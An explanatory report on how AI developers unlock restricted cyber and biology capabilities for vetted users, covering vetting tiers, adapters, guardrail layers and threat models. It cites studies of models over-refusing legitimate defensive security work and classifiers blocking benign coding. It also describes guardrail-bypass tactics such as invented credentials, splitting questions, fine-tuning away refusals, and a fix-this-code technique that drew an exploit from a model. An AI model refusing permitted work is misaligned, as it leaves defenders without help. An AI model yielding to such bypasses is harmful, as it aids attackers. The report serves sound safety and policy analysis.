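# Unlocking restricted AI capabilities for trusted users: ways to configure a model, their risks, and how to test them

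## What it means to give different users different capabilities

Differentiated access means that a developer serves one AI model in several configurations, so the help users can get from it depends on who they are. Some abilities of advanced language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) are useful to both defenders and attackers. Examples include writing exploits, which are short programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, and advising on laboratory work with viruses. A restricted capability is one the developer withholds from ordinary users because misuse could cause severe harm. An approved user is a person or organisation that the developer has vetted and granted a restricted capability.

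Suppose that a hospital's security team asks a model whether an attacker could exploit a newly announced flaw in the server that stores its X-ray images. The team has good reason to ask, because patching the server takes it offline for hours, the staff can't work through every announced flaw, and some flaws that seem serious are harmless in a particular set-up. The best answer is a small program that triggers the flaw, or an explanation of why no such program would work. Now suppose that a thief who wants to hold the images to ransom sends exactly the same request. The same program would be the best answer, and it would give the thief most of what the attack requires.

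Any single rule for all users fails in one of the two cases, because answering gives the thief a tool and refusing makes the team do the work by hand or leave it undone. A compromise, such as explaining the flaw but writing no code, gives both a little less help. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) describes this dilemma in general terms: a system that looks only at the content of a request will turn away some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through, wherever it draws the line.

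The dilemma does not arise for every request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a graded series of requests about a private codebase. From mildest to most severe, they are to find syntax errors, to find common security vulnerabilities, to write an exploit for each vulnerability found, and to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them. A rule based on content handles the first and last requests well enough. The hospital's question is close to the exploit-writing request, where content does very little to determine whether the model should help.

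### Why the model cannot simply ask

Asking users to explain why they want something doesn't reliably show whom to trust, because the explanation arrives through the same channel as the request and anyone can type it. Linder and colleagues show two requests for identical actions, one of them with an openly malicious preamble. Three frontier models refused that one and carried out the other, so an attacker who knows this can leave the preamble out.

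Users who honestly explain their purpose may even be refused more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8% of those in which the student stated an authorisation, for instance by mentioning the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. By task, they refused none of the requests about reading logs, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities (the hospital's task) and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack.

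That last comparison could mislead, since students may have mentioned their role mostly when making delicate requests. But when the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the claimed role while keeping the task, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop that is harder to attribute to differences in the requests. The absolute rates are a poor guide to current models, and they include vague, generic answers, which the study counted as refusals.

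This behavior makes some sense, because attackers often claim to be security researchers, and a model that accepted the claim would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack for this reason.

The same problem came up outside the classroom in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to analyse the attack by sending large volumes of real attack commands to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forgenex's *The Defensive AI Paradox* quotes the company as saying that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* attributes a delay in the response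 to this switch, though Hugging Face also saw an advantage in it, because the attacker's data never left the company's own machines.

The request alone does not show whether it came from the hospital or the thief. Wybitul therefore proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed institutional affiliation or an identity check like those banks perform. OpenAI's Daybreak programme takes this approach, giving vetted security teams access to less restricted models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes a pilot with an information-sharing body that serves public hospitals, among others.

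A developer who knows who is asking must still decide how much to unlock. Under the principle of least privilege in computer security, a person or program should have only the permissions that the task requires. Wybitul traces this principle to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The hospital's team needs help with testing flaws in its own systems, but not with advanced virology. If a developer marked the team as "trusted" and lifted every restriction, they would take on extra risk without helping the team do its work.

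### The parts of the system

The base model is the shared trained model that every configuration starts from. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and together determine what the model produces.

A guardrail blocks the use of an ability that the model still has. The developer may train the model to refuse, or may add a guardrail outside the model, either a filter that checks requests and answers or a monitor that tracks an account's activity over time.

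An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer attaches to a base model to change what it knows or does. The base model's weights don't change, so the developer can restore the original model by removing the adapter.

An access profile is the set of capabilities that one user, project or request may use. The hospital's profile might include ordinary assistance and exploit testing, while a vaccine laboratory's might include ordinary assistance and virology. If a developer can grant or withhold each of four restricted capabilities independently, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. In principle, the developer could train a separate model for each profile, leaving out training material on the capabilities it excludes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) regard separately trained models as the gold standard but prohibitively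 expensive at the frontier. The practical proposals therefore all try to provide many profiles from one model.

### Ability and refusal

A model that gives no help with an exploit may be able to write it but refuse, or may be unable to write it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses this distinction to classify safeguards. Its "capability limitation" category includes methods that aim to keep the ability out of the model, chiefly data filtering, which leaves the relevant material out of the training data. Its "behavioral alignment" category includes training the model to refuse. Filters and monitors form a further category, but like trained refusals, they leave the ability in the model.

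"Unlocking" refers to two different operations. If the model has an ability but refuses to use it, the developer removes the refusal for approved users. If the model lacks the ability, the developer has to supply it. An ordinary user may see no difference, because neither locked model gives a useful answer. But someone who bypasses a refusal gets the full ability, which is present in the same model that millions of people use every day, while someone who attacks a model that lacks the ability ideally gets nothing.

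A model can also both lack knowledge and be trained to refuse, and then fixing only one of these problems is not enough. A developer could teach a model advanced virology without helping approved users, because refusals from earlier training still block the answers. Removing refusals from a model that never learned virology gives users confident but poor answers.

Tests also need to distinguish refusal from inability. On a test of exploit writing, a model that refuses every question scores zero, as does a model that can't write exploits. One internal OpenAI test, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, measures only how often a model responds to advanced security requests, so a high score doesn't prove skill. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model of November 2026, beats its general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks "even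 when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The benchmarks are OpenAI's own, but if the claim is right, GPT-6 Cyber is better at security tasks as well as less likely to refuse them.

A model made "unable" to do something may still gain the ability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation, and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. A model that is very good at reading and debugging code already has some of the skills needed to write exploits, whatever its developer left out. Someone with access to the weights can also train the model further on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues measured what an attacker gains by doing this with a fixed sample of 512 passages, about half a million tokens (a token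 is a word or a piece of one). They warn that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the ability, even where the original training data never contained the subject.

A claim that a model lacks a capability means little without a measure of how much effort went into trying to elicit it. An elicitation test quantifies that effort by giving a tester a stated budget to try to recover a capability that is supposed to be locked or absent.

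### How a small adapter changes a large model

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to customise large models. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its intermediate results. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) may alter every number in W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction:

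W′ = W + BA

B is tall and thin, with d rows and r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so BA can be added to W entry by entry. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

The saving comes from r, the rank, which the developer sets far below d and k. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16:

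- W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, or about 16.8 million.
- B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights.
- The adapter therefore adds 131,072 / 16,777,216, or 0.78%.

BA can change the output of W along at most 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can use all 4,096. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions, and LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on the tasks they tried. Those tasks did not test whether a few directions are enough to hold a whole dangerous field of knowledge.

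Adapters suit differentiated access because their correction can stay separate from the original weights when the model runs. For an input x, the server computes Wx + BAx, where BAx is the adapter's correction, and leaves out that term for users without the right permission. Adapters also take little storage. Hu and colleagues made an adapter of about 35 megabytes for GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, by using rank 4 on a subset of the matrices. The model and a hundred such adapters take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred customised copies of the full model.

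A developer can add BA into W permanently, which adds no time per answer but makes it awkward to process requests that need different adapters in one batch. Keeping the adapter separate lets the developer choose which adapter to use for each request, but slows the model somewhat.

Whether BA removes a refusal or adds an ability depends on the base model and the training data. It removes a refusal when trained on examples of a model answering questions that it used to refuse, and adds an ability when trained on virology papers on top of a base model that never saw any. Roland and colleagues tried the second arrangement alongside their own method, GRAM, which builds removable modules into the network during its original training. It is therefore hard to judge the safety of an adapter-based system without knowing what the base model can do on its own.

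### Who might try to break the lock

The most common adversary is an ordinary user with the same chat access as everyone else, who tries to persuade the model to help through tactics such as rephrasing, inventing credentials, using a fictional setting, or splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. In Wybitul's example of splitting, someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system asks instead which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question any biology student might ask. Clever wording may get past a model that has the ability but refuses to use it, but wording alone achieves much less when the model lacks the ability.

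An approved user who misuses access, or a thief who steals that user's account, doesn't need to break through the restrictions because the developer has already given the account access. The damage they can do depends on how much the profile unlocks, how soon someone notices the misuse, and how fast the developer can withdraw access. The Frontier Model Forum warns that groups with enhanced access could become a route for attackers. It suggests requiring these groups to follow good security practices and watching for warning signs such as logins from unexpected places, but acknowledges that close monitoring may be inappropriate where the user handles classified material.

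The most powerful adversary can fine-tune the model or holds its weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and they can still inspect the training examples and keep their filters running. Someone who holds the weights, because the developer published them or because they were stolen, can avoid these checks and run the model without any external filters. Fine-tuning can also remove trained refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A base model that truly lacks an ability offers strong protection against this adversary, unless they have also stolen the adapter that supplies it, which at the sizes given above is a much smaller file to steal.

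### Three questions for a developer

A developer who wants to serve both the hospital and the general public first has to decide which configuration works best: relaxed guardrails, a separately trained permissive variant of the model, a secret key, an adapter, or a module that the server can switch off. The choice depends on the quality of help that approved users get, the cost, and resistance to each of the three adversaries, and a design that meets one of these criteria well may meet another badly.

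A narrower question about risk is whether it is safer to unlock a capability by attaching an adapter or to keep it in the base model behind guardrails. The argument that adapters are safer because a base model cannot leak an ability it lacks applies only to adapters that supply the ability, and only to the extent that the base model lacks it.

Testers also need to check that the other restrictions still work. The hospital's permission covers one field, but an adapter or a round of fine-tuning changes computations that affect the model's behaviour in every field. After confirming that the team can now check its X-ray server, a tester must still check whether the same configuration refuses to help with a biological virus.

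## Deciding what to unlock, for whom and for which use

A developer writing an access profile has to name the capability it unlocks and the intended use, state what evidence entitles a user to that capability, and list what stays forbidden to everyone. "Cybersecurity" is a poor name for a capability because it covers reading logs, which models already help anyone to do, as well as writing exploits. "Writing a working exploit for a flaw in a server that the user has permission to test" is better. The use needs its own entry because a user could test the server or steal data from it with the same exploit.

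### A profile for a penetration-testing firm

Suppose the hospital hires an outside firm for penetration testing, which means breaking into its network with permission and reporting how it got in. The hospital's own staff wanted to know whether a single flaw mattered, but the testers have to find flaws, write exploits for them and move through the network as an intruder would.

The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are detailed enough to build the firm's profile from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers vetted users three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The hospital's staff would fit Defense Access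 and the firm Red Team Access. The firm's profile might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Entry for the firm |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding flaws in networked systems, writing exploits for them, imitating an intruder |
| Use | Tests of the hospital's systems, at the addresses and on the dates in the signed contract |
| Users | Up to 75 people, all from the team that the firm named in its application |
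| Evidence of standing | One independent proof, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws |
| Evidence of security | Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, controls on outbound network traffic, background checks |
| Forbidden to everyone | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent |
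| Unchanged | Guardrails in every other field, including biology |

Most of these entries come from Anthropic's rules. The exceptions are the addresses and dates, which a monitor could compare with the firm's logs.

An accreditation shows that the firm does this kind of work, but not that it can keep its access from leaking, so Anthropic also asks about its controls on logins and devices. The firm only attests to these controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. A small firm with no accreditation can instead submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

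Passing this vetting doesn't allow the firm to use the model for the hospital. By default, Anthropic approves users only for work on their own organisation's systems, so the firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells. It would probably apply as a managed service, in which its staff run the model and the hospital receives a finished report but never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Without limits like these, one vetted firm could resell exploit writing to any number of unvetted clients.

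The list of forbidden uses prevents the firm from using the model for some legitimate work. A hospital might reasonably want to know whether its booking system would survive a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system until it stops responding. The firm will have to use another tool to find out.

Anthropic has its strictest test of need for its top tier, Specialized Access. Applicants must describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and operating critical infrastructure isn't a sufficient reason. The same requirement would improve any profile, because applicants would have to justify each extra capability separately.

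### Matching credentials to categories

Wybitul proposes a general system for making such decisions. The developer works with experts to sort sensitive topics into content categories, each with a risk level, and decides what verification each category requires. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for CRISPR (a gene-editing method) need an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user doesn't and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and names the credential that would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, it might allow the answer but log more and send the output for review.

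Existing safety rules tend to classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for deciding what to unlock. Wybitul would divide work with a dangerous pathogen into procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of specialised equipment, then rate each part by how often people use it for harmless and for harmful purposes. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. The precedent is weak because a laboratory technique lacks the clear boundary of a precursor, which an inspector can identify and weigh.

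Wybitul argues that verification can be a pure gain for requests the model already refuses, because a legitimate user can either accept the refusal as before or complete the check and get an answer. This is true for the user, but safety stays the same only if very few attackers can pass the check, and Wybitul assumes that developers can make the checks strict enough. An identity check costing less than $2 confirms little more than a name. Wybitul assigns it to moderate-risk categories mainly to deter misuse and leave an audit trail, so it would do little against someone using another person's identity.

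Requests that models now answer freely are a harder case, because legitimate users would have to verify themselves to keep the access they already have. Wybitul tries to show that this burden is small in pathogen biology. In a dataset of one million conversations with Claude, 0.85% had topic labels containing terms such as "virus", "genom" or "infect". Even a crude system that required verification for all of them would therefore affect few conversations.

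That estimate is less reassuring than it looks. The conversations came from the Free and Pro versions of Claude's website, so they leave out companies that use the model through their own software, as a drug developer might. An average over all users also doesn't show which users are most affected, since 0.85% of all conversations could include nearly all of a virologist's. And the figure doesn't apply to cyber, where sensitive requests are mixed in with ordinary programming.

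Credentials also give less assurance than the framework needs. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has trained to handle pathogens, but not what they plan to do. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. People like these might hold every credential on the list. Anthropic acted on a pattern in the users' activity, which suggests that verification has to be combined with monitoring.

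Wybitul acknowledges several of these gaps. The first version of the paper proposed only two levels and required an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution for high-risk topics. It left the choice of verification methods and risk categories to future work. The revised version adds that certificates available in only some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance. Nobody had yet tested whether a classifier could sort a model's outputs into risk categories well enough for the scheme to work.

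### What vetting requires in cyber and in biology

OpenAI vets users in both fields but has different requirements for each. Any adult can apply for Blue, the lower tier of its Daybreak cyber programme, but only organisations can apply for Red, which relaxes refusals on more models. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users may test systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but may not pass their access on to customers.

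In biology the applicant is an organisation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also call for internal channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

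That programme covers OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science research model, launched in April 2026 and has its own review. In May, OpenAI extended it to biodefence. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for developers working on problems such as early detection of outbreaks and screening of DNA orders, and trusted access for selected US government and allied partners. Early recipients included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. An applicant's mission seems to matter at least as much as its credentials for this access, and a capable laboratory whose work is unrelated to public health would need another route.

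OpenAI does not explain why it treats the two fields differently, but there are plausible reasons. Written permission from the target's owner separates a penetration test from a crime. Nobody can give that kind of consent for an experiment on a virus, so a developer has to rely on the institution that supervises the scientist. Security researchers also leave public records, such as CVE credits, that an outsider can check quickly. And nobody can recall a virus once it is released, whereas a company can patch its software after an attack.

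Anthropic's cyber rules are more developed than its biology rules were in August 2026. At that time, Anthropic still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to Opus 5. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to open trusted access.

Some conditions for access are unrelated to an applicant's skill or honesty. In October 2026, Anthropic listed factors that could count against an organisation in its cyber programme, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A good penetration-testing firm might therefore be refused because of its clients.

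### When the useful and harmful parts are the same

Writing a narrow profile is easier than making a model follow it. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong guardrails for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer guardrails for a small group of vetted cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

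According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and the surest way to check the repair is to run code that used to trigger the flaw. An AI developer that blocks a model from finding and triggering flaws therefore also prevents much of the fixing.

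Anthropic then trained a classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably benign, because of a deliberate "safety margin".

The same problem arises in biology with the question about viral surface proteins. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of concepts essential for harmless work, in which case finer categories don't help.

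The developer must then either unlock the whole capability for approved users or withhold it entirely. If it unlocks the capability, the limits on use have to come from outside the model. For example, the penetration-testing firm stays within the hospital's systems only because it has signed a contract and somebody may check the logs.

### Conditions that a developer cannot check

In response to Amazon's findings, the US government imposed an access rule that Anthropic could not apply. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish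 it, so its exact scope and reasoning are known mostly second-hand, as Hoefer cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

Nationality is hard to check. An email address or payment card doesn't establish it, and a user's location isn't enough either, because the directive covered foreigners living in the United States. A passport would establish it for one person with one account. But as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, many requests come from internal company tools and autonomous agents. The developer may then know which company is calling the model but not which employee, if any, is behind the request.

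On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the condition and allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organisations. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The new rule was workable because a server can check whether an account belongs to a listed organisation. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

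A list of approved users leaves the difficult decisions to whoever draws it up. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were "deciding company by company who gets access", with no law or oversight. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default.

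A developer can avoid the technical part of this problem by working out, for each condition in a profile, how the server will verify it when a request arrives and what should happen if the server can't. Anthropic had no time to build a check, so it saw a complete shutdown as the only way to comply.

### The objection from defenders

Some defenders argue that this vetting burdens the wrong people. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode as saying that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". An attacker can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals without anyone's approval, while a defender has to apply for access. Lambert was welcoming his company's own admission to Anthropic's programme, and his remark is not evidence of which models attackers use. But the argument requires only that attackers could do this, even if few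 do so already.

The force of this argument depends on what open-weight models can do. After the Amazon report, Anthropic asked other models to demonstrate the exploit that Fable 5 had produced. All of them succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a line of open-weight models. Blocking Fable 5 from a task like that inconveniences defenders and barely slows an attacker. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was arguing for its model's return. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also dismissed the case for the ban. According to AsiaOne, he told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed it had a factual basis.

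The objection is much weaker for abilities that no open-weight model has. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, restricting it denies attackers something they can't download, at least until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's guardrails) partly by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. The same measure would be a sensible way to decide whether a capability should require vetting, and a developer would have to repeat the assessment as open-weight models improve.

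Developers mostly reply that defenders do need the strongest models and will get them through vetting. OpenAI presents Rosalind Biodefense as a way to give defenders an advantage. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises wider vetted access and $35 million in credits for work such as patching open-source software.

This is a good reply for defenders who can get approval in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. Hugging Face's staff, whose requests were blocked while they were analysing an attack, could hardly have waited that long, so security teams need to apply before an emergency. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tier at either company, however skilled they are. Approved users may still get refusals for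 permitted work. Many small organisations have no security staff who could apply and depend on outside firms like the one the hospital hired, so whether the reply works for them depends on how readily developers approve work for clients.

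## Relaxing filters and refusals for approved users

Once a developer has approved the hospital's testing firm, the simplest way to get the firm's requests answered is to relax some of the guardrails around the model and leave the model itself unchanged. This works only because the model can already write exploits. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide restricted cyber capabilities this way.

### The layers between a request and an answer

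A request for an exploit has to get past several guardrails, and a developer can relax some of them without changing the others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three groups of guardrails for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection, which looks for abuse afterwards. A classifier is a program that sorts input into categories, such as "routine coding" and "exploit development".

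Trained refusals are part of the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the training covers actions as well as answers, so a model running commands on a computer also learns to avoid harmful steps. A server can't delete these refusals for one customer, because every customer uses the same weights. To relax them for approved users, the developer has to train a second version of the model or train the original to change its behaviour when it receives a signal.

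Filters outside the model are easier to relax. A common design has two stages. A small, fast topic classifier checks every message for sensitive subjects. Most messages contain none and skip the second stage. A slower reasoning model checks the rest against the developer's written policy and determines whether to block the answer. The topic classifier would flag the hospital's question about its X-ray server, and the reasoning model would have to determine whether a program that triggers the flaw is acceptable.

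A developer can leave the topic classifier unchanged and give the reasoning model a more permissive policy for approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a change of this kind, in which approved defenders met fewer classifier refusals when analysing malware or checking patches. The safeguards still blocked stealing credentials, evading detection, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

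By August 2026, OpenAI was describing a broader change, saying that its Daybreak Blue tier "removes those guardrails" (the filters that screen cyber requests) from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. But on its help page, OpenAI promises only reduced refusals and warns that some safeguards can still apply after approval, even in the higher tier. Approved users should expect fewer interruptions in ordinary security work and no change in other fields.

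With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added another kind of filter, a classifier that runs on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, such a classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. It can sometimes catch a harmful request in harmless-looking words, because the model has to interpret the disguised request before it can answer. It also takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. For an approved user, the server could raise the threshold or ignore the flag. OpenAI counts these classifiers among its system-level safeguards, so Daybreak Blue presumably relaxes them along with the text filters.

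Account-level enforcement deals with harm that can't be detected from any single message. The system card gives the example of a user who combines permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and tools into an attack. The developer can respond by restricting or banning the account. This enforcement stays on for approved users, and it matters more for them because fewer filters check their messages first.

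Approved users are also still subject to a monitor that checks whether the model itself is exceeding its authority. OpenAI runs it whenever an outside customer's Astra uses tools, and it checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If the task is running through the API, which lets a company's own software call the model, the task stops. The monitor could therefore end a penetration tester's long-running task even though OpenAI trusts the tester.

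### How much each layer contributes

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. According to the system card, the tests used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly.

Even 91.5% is too low for a model to rely on its own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

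1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

If a filter independently caught nine out of ten of the attempts that got past the model, the chance of success per attempt would fall to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to about 8%. Removing the filter for an approved account would raise the ten-attempt chance back to 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and a disguise that gets past the model may get past the filter too. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. It also looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI says its automated search for them before releasing GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip.

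### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot used identity checks to reduce friction for defenders using the ordinary model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

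In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes the model as less likely to refuse legitimate security tasks. The model also added binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and a permissive variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

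OpenAI's examples from May show how these levels differed. In one, the user asked for a program demonstrating a published flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either a filter stopped the conversation or the model declined and offered alternatives such as a version scanner. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 built a small vulnerable server and an exploit that worked against it. The hospital's own staff could use the exploit to check whether the flaw affected the hospital.

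OpenAI attributes the gain from trusted access to fewer classifier refusals, but in this example the model's own refusal disappeared too. Either the approved configuration also changed the model's behavior, or GPT-5.5 refused such requests only some of the time.

In another prompt, the user asked the model to test the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to plan a check without exploiting anything. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to probe the address, try the exploit and save the output from any machine it broke into, then tested the program on the vulnerable server. The hospital's penetration testers need this kind of help, but the prompt contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack the address.

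At this stage, the permissive variant was meant to unlock abilities that GPT-5.5 already had. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In June, OpenAI described its update to GPT-5.5-Cyber as "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). After this update, switching to the permissive variant could give an approved user new capabilities as well as fewer refusals.

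In August, OpenAI added two tiers of trusted access to Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue relaxed the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red gave access to specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

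### The current tiers and the switch

The tiers no longer divide neatly into relaxed general models and specialised ones, because Red now relaxes refusals on general models too. OpenAI sets out the arrangement as follows:

| Model | Daybreak off or not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported general models; GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
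| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
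| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a separate approval |

Blue users get the same safeguards as the public on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Independent researchers can apply only for Blue, so they have to choose between a relaxed older model and a restricted newer one. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch.

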